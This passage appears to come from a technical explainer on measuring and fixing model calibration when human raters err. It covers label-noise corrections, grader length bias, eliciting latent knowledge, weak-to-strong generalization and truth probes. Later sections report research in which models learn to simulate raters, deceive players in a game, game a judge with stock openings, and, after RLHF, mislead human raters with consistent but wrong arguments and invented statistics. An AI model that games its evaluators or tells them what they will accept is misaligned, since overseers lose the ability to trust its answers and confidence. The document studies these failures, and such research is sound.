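Raw judgments made calibration worse in every case. Corrected labels improved it except with temperature scaling on the medical expenditure data, where the ECE rose from 10.65% to 12.09%. The cause is probably temperature scaling rather than the labels. Temperature scaling leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a model whose probabilities are all too high or all too low. In one simulation, it left an ECE of 6.6% even when fitted to true labels, while Platt scaling left 0.6%. Temperature scaling also minimizes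 the logarithmic score, and a better score doesn't guarantee a lower ECE.

The corrected test would have shown a developer which adjustments had worked. Averaged over the four datasets, it estimated the ECE at 8.3% before any adjustment, 10.1% after histogram recalibration to raw judgments and 1.3% after recalibration to corrected labels. Measured with true labels, the ECE was 8.0%, 10.1% and 1.4%, respectively.

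CIFAR-10N, the dataset of human-labeled photographs of animals and vehicles from the earlier section, is a harder test than the simulated raters. The table lists the full figures, including the noise-corrected ECE.

| Histogram recalibration | ECE against reference labels | ECE against average votes | Noise-corrected ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| To the average votes | 4.4% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
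| To corrected labels | 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.5% |

Scoring against the votes and scoring against the reference labels give different answers about which adjustment worked. The noise-corrected ECE, computed from the votes alone, was within 0.4 points of the reference figure in every row. An earlier study found that people's errors on these photographs depend on what the image looks like, so the method's assumptions probably don't hold exactly. The close match is therefore encouraging, but the task is easy, which makes shared misconceptions unlikely.

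### Correcting from a single label

The same idea can work with only one label per example if the error rates come from another source. *Confidence Calibration of a Medical Imaging Classification System* (Penso, Frenkel and Goldberger, 2024) applies it to models that choose a diagnosis from a fixed list. Penso's doctoral thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), gives the derivation.

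The simplest version assumes *uniform noise*: a share f of the labels is wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 diagnoses. A prediction matches the recorded label if both are right, or if the prediction is wrong and the label happens to be wrong in the same way. If a share m of the predictions in a bin is correct, the share that matches is

(1 − f)m + f/(k − 1) × (1 − m).

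This is the acceptance formula with b = 1 − f and a = f/(k − 1). With seven diagnoses and 20% wrong labels, b is 0.8 and a is 0.033, so a bin in which 72% of predictions match their labels has an accuracy of about 90%. Penso's method solves for the accuracy in every bin, then finds the temperature that brings confidence closest to those accuracies.

A more general version allows some labeling errors to be more common than others, such as mistaking one skin lesion for a similar one. It needs a table of the probability that each true diagnosis is recorded as each of the others. Both versions assume that errors depend only on the true diagnosis, so they treat an ambiguous image as no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one with the same diagnosis.

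Penso tested the uniform version on medical images after replacing 20% of the labels used for calibration. The table gives the results for one type of network, measured with a variant of ECE that puts the same number of predictions in each bin.

| Images | Unadjusted | Temperature, faulty labels | Temperature, corrected | Temperature, true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 4.6% | 11.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
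| Skin lesions | 3.5% | 18.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Colon tissue | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

Ordinary temperature scaling made calibration worse in all three cases. Wrong labels make the network seem less accurate than it is, so the method lowers its confidence too far. Wrong labels also harmed calibration more than accuracy. When Penso put wrong labels in the training data too, at a rate of 20%, accuracy on the skin lesions fell only from 90.9% to 89.8%, but ordinary temperature scaling left a calibration error of 19%.

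The method in the table used knowledge of how the labels had been corrupted. Estimating this from the faulty labels was less reliable. On the chest X-rays, more than 60% of which show no disease, the estimated correction left an error of 12.8% when 5% of the labels were wrong, compared with 5.9% without correction. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the error was 7.3% with the correction and 12.0% without it. Penso explains that nobody has a reliable way to estimate such error rates when one category dominates. A developer with bad estimates of a and b may therefore do better not to correct, particularly if most of the labels are right.

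When raters only accept or reject a chatbot's answers, estimating a and b from one judgment per answer also requires anchor points, which hard questions may lack.

### Errors that vary with confidence

All these corrections assume the same error rates in every bin. That is doubtful, because the wrong answers a model gives with high confidence probably have features that make them look right, and those features may well fool raters too.

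Suppose the usual rater still accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones overall, but accepts 50% of the wrong answers given with confidence 0.90 and 9% of the other wrong answers. The corrected test then gives these results for the original model.

| Confidence | Share correct | Share accepted | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
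| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The model is 6 points overconfident in its top group but appears 1 point underconfident in the corrected test. In the bottom group, it is perfectly calibrated but appears 8 points overconfident. The raw acceptance rates happen to be closer to the truth in all three groups. Yet the corrected ECE is 0.07, close to the true 0.06, and the estimated overall accuracy is exactly right at 70%. An expert check of randomly chosen answers would confirm that a is 0.2 and b is 0.9, and would reveal the problem only if it compared these rates at different levels of confidence.

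World 2 from the previous section is a more extreme case, because its plausible errors are indistinguishable from correct answers. A model calibrated to truth gives 0.83 to the 6,000 answers that look correct and 0 to the obviously wrong ones. Its corrected ECE is 0.10 with a = 0.2, the value the votes suggest. An overconfident model that gives 1.00 to the answers that look correct has a true ECE of 0.10 but a corrected ECE of zero. Using the true average of a, 0.34, adds 0.10 to both corrected figures, so the overconfident model still scores better.

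Recalibration doesn't expose the problem either. If a developer adjusts the model with corrected labels and tests it with labels corrected in the same way, any mistake in the correction affects both the adjustment and the test, so the model still appears calibrated.

### When confidence and correctness labels share a bias

Raters' errors can vary with a model's confidence even if the raters never see it, as long as the errors and the confidence both depend on some other feature of the answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studies how such shared biases affect AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. Developers often use AUROC to compare ways of measuring confidence.

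Their proof starts with errors that are unrelated to confidence once the truth is fixed. Take one accepted and one rejected answer at random. Let u be the share of accepted answers that are correct and v the share of rejected answers that are incorrect. There are four possibilities:

- With probability uv, both verdicts are right, and the accepted answer has the higher confidence with a probability equal to the true AUROC.
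- With probability (1 − u)(1 − v), both verdicts are wrong, so this probability is 1 − AUROC.
- With probability u(1 − v), both answers are correct, and either is equally likely to have the higher confidence.
- With probability (1 − u)v, both are incorrect, and the chance is again one half.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC − ½ = (u + v − 1)(true AUROC − ½).

For the usual rater and the 1,000 answers, u is 0.91 and v is 0.77, which gives the shrinkage factor of 0.69 from an earlier section. This factor is the same for every confidence measure, so the best measure still ranks first if there is enough data and u + v is above 1.

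The argument fails if the errors are related to confidence, because the verdict is then related to confidence even after accounting for the truth. A confidence measure scores better than it should if the person or program marking the answers tends to wrongly accept those the measure rates highly, and worse if the relation is reversed. The distortion differs between measures, so it can change their ranking.

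For example, a grader that favors short answers can make a useless confidence measure score higher than a useful one. Suppose that half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and that half of each kind are correct. The grader accepts 90% of the correct short answers and 40% of the incorrect short ones, but 60% of the correct long answers and 10% of the incorrect long ones. A measure that gives short answers higher confidence has a true AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. But its measured AUROC is 0.65, because 65% of the accepted answers are short and 65% of the rejected ones are long. A measure that is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.70 gets a measured AUROC of 0.60.

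Correcting the labels wouldn't help in this case. The grader's average rates are a = 0.25 and b = 0.75, so the formula turns the 65% acceptance rate for short answers into 0.80 and the 35% rate for long ones into 0.20. A model that assigned 0.80 to every short answer and 0.20 to every long one would have a noise-corrected ECE of zero, although both kinds are right half the time.

Graders of this kind are common in research on language models. Many studies mark an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, with a penalty for extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 out of 1, and several studies count anything below 0.5 as wrong. A popular confidence measure multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its answer, and the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Short answers therefore do well on both the overlap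 score and the confidence measure.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence measures on four question-answering datasets, using answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters. They marked the answers with seven automatic methods, and the ranking of the confidence measures changed with the marking method. Under methods based on word overlap or on similarity between numerical representations of the texts, answer length alone was a competitive confidence measure. When other language models did the marking, answer length ranked last.

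To find out which marking method to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed best with the raters and showed the least length bias. But the raters were told to compare each answer with the reference answer and ignore what they knew about the subject, so the comparison shows which method best applies an answer key and can't reveal mistakes in the key. Santilli and colleagues also warn that if the same language model supplies the confidence and judges the answers, its errors may inflate the result.

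Training on human judgments can give a model the same biases as the people who label the test. If the model has learned from its raters to favor fluent answers, a test labeled by similar raters may rank it above a model whose confidence is a better guide to the truth.

### Testing calibration within groups

One response to a suspected bias is to test short and long answers separately. *Multicalibration* requires confidence to match the share of correct answers both overall and within each of many groups, such as answers on the same topic or of similar length. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to test this without a true label for every example.

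A developer can test calibration with a sample of answers confirmed as correct, a larger collection of unmarked answers, and the overall share of answers that are correct. For the original model, 70% of all answers are correct, and 60% of the confirmed answers have confidence 0.90. Correct answers at that confidence therefore make up 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all answers. Half of all answers have confidence 0.90, so calibration would require that figure to be 45%. The shortfall is 3% of all answers, or 6 percentage points within the group. The same calculation works for short answers, medical answers or any other group.

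A developer can also test calibration with two collections of unmarked answers if it knows what share of each is correct and the shares differ. The answers the usual rater accepted and those the rater rejected are two such collections, 91% and 23% correct, so this method is closely related to the corrected labels used above.

Sampling error grows slowly as more groups are tested, with the square root of the logarithm of the product of the numbers of groups and bins. With ten bins, going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises it by less than 40%. Futami and Ishida also give an algorithm for repairing violations. It repeatedly finds a group and a range of confidence where the corrected gap is too large and shifts the confidence there slightly, until no large gap remains. On the four tabular datasets that Hanada and Futami later used, their estimates from confirmed and unmarked examples, and from two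 unmarked collections, were mostly close to those from true labels.

But testing by group doesn't remove a bias in the labels. The confirmed answers have to be representative of all correct answers. If the developer mostly confirmed short ones, the test will overestimate how many short answers are correct. The two unmarked collections have the same weakness. In the length example, where 65% of the accepted answers are short, applying the average error rates would again give estimates of 80% correct for short answers and 20% for long ones.

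The developer can correct for this by estimating a and b separately for each group. The grader accepts 40% of wrong short answers and 90% of correct ones, so the corrected estimate for short answers is (0.65 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.50. The estimate for long answers is (0.35 − 0.10)/0.50 = 0.50, and both are correct. With at least three independent raters per answer, the developer can estimate these rates from the votes within each group. This method works for length, topic or any other feature the developer knows to check. It fails in World 2, where no recorded feature separates the plausible errors from the correct answers.

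## Does a capable model learn the truth or the rater's verdict?

In World 2, a tenth of the answers are wrong but so plausible that raters accept them as often as correct ones, so collecting more votes cannot reveal the errors. A language model might still detect them. Its training text may include the journal article that refutes a popular belief, or it may be able to find the gap in a long proof. Whether its confidence reflects this information depends on what it learns from the raters' verdicts.

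Suppose the model can tell apart the three kinds of answer in World 2: correct (half of the answers), plausible but wrong, and obviously wrong. The table compares three ways of reporting confidence by their expected squared error against a single rater's verdicts.

| What the model reports | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Obviously wrong | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
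| The truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.220 |
| The best forecast that depends only on the truth | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.157 |
| The chance of acceptance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.118 |

Reporting the chance of acceptance gets the lowest penalty, although it gives plausible errors the same confidence as correct answers. The forecast in the middle row is miscalibrated, but it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so a developer who knew a and b could convert it into the truth. No conversion would work for the forecast in the last row, because it no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

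The last forecast's advantage over the middle one, 0.039 here, depends on how common plausible errors are in training. If they made up one training answer in a thousand, and half the answers were still correct, the advantage would be about 0.0005. If there were none, the two forecasts would be identical during training and differ only when plausible errors turned up later.

### An honest reporter and a human simulator

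*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks normal. To predict that footage, the system must somehow represent the tampering, so it has information that a person watching the footage does not.

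The developers add a *reporter*, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to judge. This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to infer what a person would conclude from them.

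If people judge every training scene correctly, both reporters give the same answers on those scenes and have the same loss. Their answers differ when the camera has been fooled, which is when the answer matters. If people misjudge some training scenes, the simulator reproduces their mistakes and so has the lower loss.

Christiano and his coauthors looked for extra penalties that would make training produce the translator. Penalizing slow computation seemed to help, but none of their ideas worked in every case they could construct. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for solutions, describes how one similar proposal fails. The proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, since a simulator may give the same reassuring answer whatever the predictor represents. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of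 random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary as required but still contain nothing beyond what a person could infer.

### Predictable mistakes in training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how variables, decisions and rewards affect one another. Their first theorem has four main premises:

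1. A question has a right answer, Y, and the rater makes a best guess at it from what the rater can see.
2. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the rater's guess and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The rater makes *learnable mistakes*. In at least one training situation, given the model's information, the answer that the rater will most probably give differs from the answer that is most probably true.
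4. The model is *robustly capable*, meaning that it earns the highest possible expected reward in every training situation.

Where the two answers differ, the rater's answer earns more, so a robustly capable model gives it. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator, because the judge may be a program or a committee instead of a person. They also call it dishonest, since they define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable.

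That last step works only if the model's own best guess is right. The proof bases this on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that any agent performing nearly optimally under every change to its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. A model with the same misconception as the rater would give the same wrong answer even when reporting its own best guess.

The theorem is about best guesses, and the rater's mistakes distort confidence more easily. With the usual rater, the best guess about the verdict differs from the best guess about the truth only for answers whose chance of being correct is between 0.43 and 0.50. Outside that range, a model that says only "correct" or "incorrect" scores best by giving its best guess about the truth. But a model that states a probability scores best, at nearly every level, by stating one that differs from the answer's chance of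 being correct.

### Perfect labels in training

The second theorem covers the case where the training labels contain no mistakes. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. The model will later see code with subtle bugs that the engineer would miss. During training, a model that predicts whether code works and one that predicts the engineer's opinion behave identically, so both fit the labels perfectly. A training procedure is *indifferent* between robustly capable models if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Such a procedure may produce the model that predicts the engineer's opinion, even on code whose bugs the engineer would miss.

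The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the indifference premise. By the same reasoning, the procedure might produce a model that is right throughout training and answers "correct" to everything afterwards, or it might produce the honest model. The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't give the probability of any of these outcomes.

Simulators deserve more attention than the model that always says "correct" because they might be easy to learn. Human-written text reveals a lot about what people believe and which mistakes they make, so before a language model sees any verdicts, it probably already has most of the information it needs to predict a rater's.

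### How far the premises hold

Real models aren't optimal in every training situation, which matters most for rare mistakes. In World 2, a model's loss is a third higher if it tracks the truth than if it tracks acceptance (0.157 against 0.118), so a capable model will probably learn to predict acceptance. If only one answer in a thousand is a plausible error, the difference in loss is so small that a finite training run may never remove it. Even optimal performance in training doesn't determine how a model behaves elsewhere. It could copy the raters' mistakes about medicine, where it has seen them, and report the truth about chemistry.

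The first theorem also assumes that the model's answer affects nothing except its reward. A rater who reads the model's argument before judging may be persuaded by it, which breaks this assumption (see "Do rater error rates stay the same as the model changes?"). The assumption holds for a confidence score that the rater never sees, provided the answer is already fixed.

Indifference is the least realistic premise, because neural networks trained in the usual way tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) argues that this tendency can correct scattered errors in feedback, because a model that already represents the intended concept can use it to fit most of the data without fitting the exceptions. Systematic errors are different because "raters like it when the model agrees with them" is also a simple pattern,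 and learning it reduces the loss on many examples at once.

A preference for simplicity therefore helps only if the truth is simpler for the model to compute than the raters' opinion. If a model has to represent physics to make its predictions, "the diamond is gone" may be easier to compute than "a guard would think the diamond is gone". But for a claim that most people get wrong, the popular answer may be easier.

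The theorems also assume that developers can judge a model only by its behavior. If developers could inspect its internal computation and reject simulators, they would no longer treat all models that fit the labels equally.

### Do strong models copy weak labels?

In the best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small model, the teacher, in place of the fallible rater. They trained the teacher on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on true labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the comparison model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the comparison model.

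The students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered only about a tenth. Another version added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Because the term rewards confidence whether or not it is warranted, these accuracy gains are not evidence of better calibration.

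The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they repeated some errors. When the gap in size between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all of the data once, as if it learned the task before it learned the teacher's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding that point requires true labels. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones.

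A further test by Burns and colleagues separates errors that a student can imitate from errors that it can't. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features that one model computes for science exam questions. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. When they instead trained a student on true labels flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to a teacher's labels. The student removed these random errors but kept the teacher's systematic ones, so it was roughly as accurate as the teacher had been without the flips.

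They also made the teacher trivial to imitate by adding its verdict to every question, in a sentence like "I think this is correct." The students then recovered only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the extra confidence term, the students recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

This matters because human mistakes are probably easier for a language model to predict than a small neural network's mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between their experiment and people supervising very capable models. Their students may have succeeded partly because the teachers' errors were hard to predict.

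The favorable result with random errors applies only to accuracy. The student's confidence can still be too low, as it was in Khan and Misri's experiment with deliberately wrong labels.

### When a student filters out its teacher's errors

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the existing explanations from later theoretical work for why students improve on their teachers into three kinds. The student may be able to represent more than the teacher, its training may penalize complicated solutions more strongly, or training may stop before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors.

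The student's improvement over the teacher can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. For one type of target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to about a hundredth. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

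*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact account of a simpler case, in which students are linear and minimize squared error. In the most basic version, the student inherits all of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Two sets of teachers with the same average squared error, 5, can therefore produce students with errors of 3 and 6. By the same formula, a student that could represent everything would inherit every error. Capacity alone therefore does not protect a model from the mistakes of human raters if the model can predict them.

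The filter can also remove something true. In an example by Li and Cai, the teacher's labels include a component that the student can't represent. If that component is part of the truth, dropping it raises the error from 3.25 for the teacher to 4.25 for the student. If the truth contains the opposite of that component, dropping it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The inputs, the labels and the student are the same in both cases, so a developer who sees a student disagree with its teacher can't tell from this data which of them is more accurate. A modest number of trusted labels would be enough to tell.

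### Telling the model which rater to simulate

Harris and his coauthors accept that a model may learn to predict its raters, and try to use this. During training, each prompt describes the rater who will judge the answer. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better rater than any in training. They hope the model will then answer as that rater would want.

In one test, a model with 7 billion parameters judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Some simulated raters were easily swayed and gave a large reward for agreeing with the user, even if the sum was wrong. After ordinary training on these rewards, the model accepted 47.9% of the wrong sums, about as many as before training. When training included descriptions of how easily each rater was swayed, and the final test described a rater who could not be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6%. The method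 worked in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

The training data made this easier than it might be in practice. With the less suggestible raters, the model got more reward for rejecting a wrong sum than for accepting it, so the data contained direct evidence that stricter raters reward the truth. The developer also has to know the raters' flaws to describe them. If everyone believes the same false thing, the developer won't know to include it in the description of the training raters.

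### Does a student inherit its teacher's calibration?

Most of this work measures accuracy. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also consider calibration. Let d be the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero if they are identical. For questions with two possible answers, their theorem becomes

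|ECE of student − ECE of teacher| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d)).

At d = 0.01, the two calibration errors can differ by at most 10 percentage points, and at d = 0.0001 by at most 1. As the student imitates its teacher more closely, its calibration error approaches the teacher's, whether that error is large or small.

The theorem is too strong as stated, because it compares confidence with the share correct at each exact value of confidence. Suppose a teacher gives 0.70 to every answer and 70% of them are correct, so its ECE is zero. A student gives 0.71 to the correct answers and 0.69 to the wrong ones. The divergence d is about 0.00024, so the bound would limit the student's ECE to less than 2 points. But every answer at 0.71 is correct and every answer at 0.69 is wrong, so the student's ECE is 41 points. The bound holds if ECE is calculated over the same fixed groups of answers for both models. If all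 the answers here form one group, the student's average confidence is 0.704 and its ECE is 0.4 points.

Yao and colleagues tested the idea on small language models from two families. The Pythia models had 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and the largest of the four GPT-2 models had about 1.5 billion. The models learned to predict which of two replies to a prompt was the preferred, harmless one. Each stage of the experiment used 4,000 examples.

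When students trained for longer on the labels of the smallest model in their family, their accuracy and ECE both fell toward the teacher's. Their calibration improved because the small teachers were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.049 for Pythia and 0.042 for GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 model even became less accurate than its teacher, which was right 91% of the time. As teacher size increased, the students' ECE first fell and then rose.

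These results are consistent with students drifting toward their teachers, but they are weak evidence about how fast a leading model would drift toward human raters, because the models are tiny by current standards. The test labels were also recorded preferences, so the "truth" in this experiment is itself a set of judgments.

### Reading the truth from internal states

If a model's output may follow the raters' verdicts rather than the truth, developers can look for the truth inside the model. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the numbers computed in one layer of the network and predicts whether a statement is true.

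*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests probes on models that were each trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for instance, a sum counts as correct for Bob if its first digit is one too high. The paper covers 12 such tasks and 96 models, with up to 12 billion parameters.

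In the hardest test, probes trained only on Alice's easy questions were applied to Bob's hard ones, where the model's output was often wrong. The best type of probe had an AUROC of 0.79 against the truth, compared with 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's mistakes and 0.87 for one trained on the right answers to Alice's hard questions. It therefore recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores. The model evidently still represented the right answer when its output was wrong.

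In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions usually still tracked the truth on Bob's, but in later layers some tracked the model's upcoming output instead. Both behaviors fit the training data, because the truth and the output agree on Alice's questions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports the same pattern in a game where the model deceives some players. Probes trained on cases where the model was truthful tracked the truth in the middle layers but gave inverted answers in later ones. A probe that does worse than chance therefore doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the truth. The paper recommends training probes on both truthful and deceptive examples when labeled ones exist.

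Probes face the same ambiguity as the reporter in the vault. Developers train them on questions that people can answer reliably, where "true" and "what a person would accept" coincide, so a probe may learn to detect either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this with a dataset in which the objective truth and the answer the user expects differ. In Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, probes trained on any one of five ordinary kinds of truth worked well on the other four. They did poorly when the model lied to agree with a user, or lied in a setting where the expected answer was reversed. A probe trained on all the kinds of examples together did well on all of them, so the information was in the model, but finding it took labeled examples of the relevant kind of lie.

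Probes trained without truth labels avoid copying the raters' mistakes, but they have worked less well. One such method looks for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, it recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions.

It may also be harder to extract the truth from a model trained on human verdicts than from the quirky models. Each quirky model had learned both the right answer and the wrong one, and a name in the prompt indicated which to give. Raters' mistakes have no such marker, and a model trained only on the mistaken answer would contain no correct answer to extract.

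Even a successful probe only ranks answers. To turn its score into a probability, a developer needs to know how often answers with that score are correct. The developer can measure this on the easy questions, but the same score may correspond to a different accuracy on hard ones, where the developer again has only the raters' verdicts.

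## Do rater error rates stay the same as the model changes?

Rater error rates depend on the model as well as the raters. The acceptance rate a, for example, is an average over the wrong answers that a particular model gives. In World 2, raters accept 90% of plausible errors and 20% of obvious ones, and a is 0.34 because one wrong answer in five is plausible. If half of another model's wrong answers were plausible, a would be 0.55 with the same raters.

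*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 15 language models that solved problems and judged one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The same judge therefore had a rate of accepting wrong solutions, *a*, of 0.32 for one model and 0.83 for the other. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's mistakes didn't come from a harder set. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while strong models carried an early mistake consistently through to the end.

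The other rate, b, depended mainly on how hard the problem was. Judges often worked out their own answer and rejected a correct solution that differed from it. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections involved this mistake.

So a developer can't measure *a* on mistakes written for the purpose, or on another model's mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) makes this point about automatic checkers, which can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones a particular model tends to make.

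### How training on approval changes the mistakes

A simple training scheme can raise a even if raters judge each kind of answer exactly as before. Suppose a developer collects the answers a World 2 rater has accepted and trains the model to produce correct answers, plausible errors and obvious errors in the same proportions. Out of 100 original answers, the rater accepts 45 correct ones, 9 plausible errors and 8 obvious errors. After one round of training, 45/62, or 73%, of the model's answers are correct. Plausible errors now make up 9 of every 17 mistakes, so raters accept 57% of the wrong answers.

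| Rounds of training | Correct | Wrong answers accepted (a) | All answers accepted | Accuracy estimated with the original a and b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 34% | 62% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 57% | 81% | 84% |
| 2 | 81% | 78% | 88% | 96% |

The model does improve, but its estimated accuracy rises faster than its true accuracy. More rounds would remove the remaining obvious errors and bring the estimate to 100%. True accuracy would stop at 83%, because raters accept plausible errors as often as correct answers and training therefore never separates the two. At that point a would equal b, and the verdicts would no longer indicate which answers are right.

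There is less direct evidence from real training runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use as rewards, and found that nearly all the published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. The few exceptions have mixed results. When a weak model judged medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In another study, the programming tests passed some wrong programs, but the problem did not grow over 800 training steps.

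Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Stock openings could mislead one judge, and after a model was trained against that judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

### An experiment with human raters

The best-known experiment with people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually train a *reward model* to predict human ratings, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

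The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even at the time.

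For question answering, Wen and colleagues used rewards from two models, one trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task, the other a general model trained on preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they gave a reward if a program passed the two simplest tests. They meant this to imitate their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The correlation between this reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63).

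Human raters then judged the models before and after training. For question answering, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each answer. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Raters in both groups didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
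| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong responses to the same question. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they did not become lazier.

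The raters' written comments help explain the change. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent, and some included invented statistics that a rater found convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the rater had written.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the earlier increase.

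With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time. If half of the answers are correct, the share of wrong verdicts is (1 − (b − a))/2, where b is the rate at which raters accept right answers and a is the rate at which they accept wrong ones. An error rate above 50% therefore means that raters accept wrong answers more often than right ones. Ranking answers by their chance of acceptance would then put the wrong ones on top.

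### Was the training realistic?

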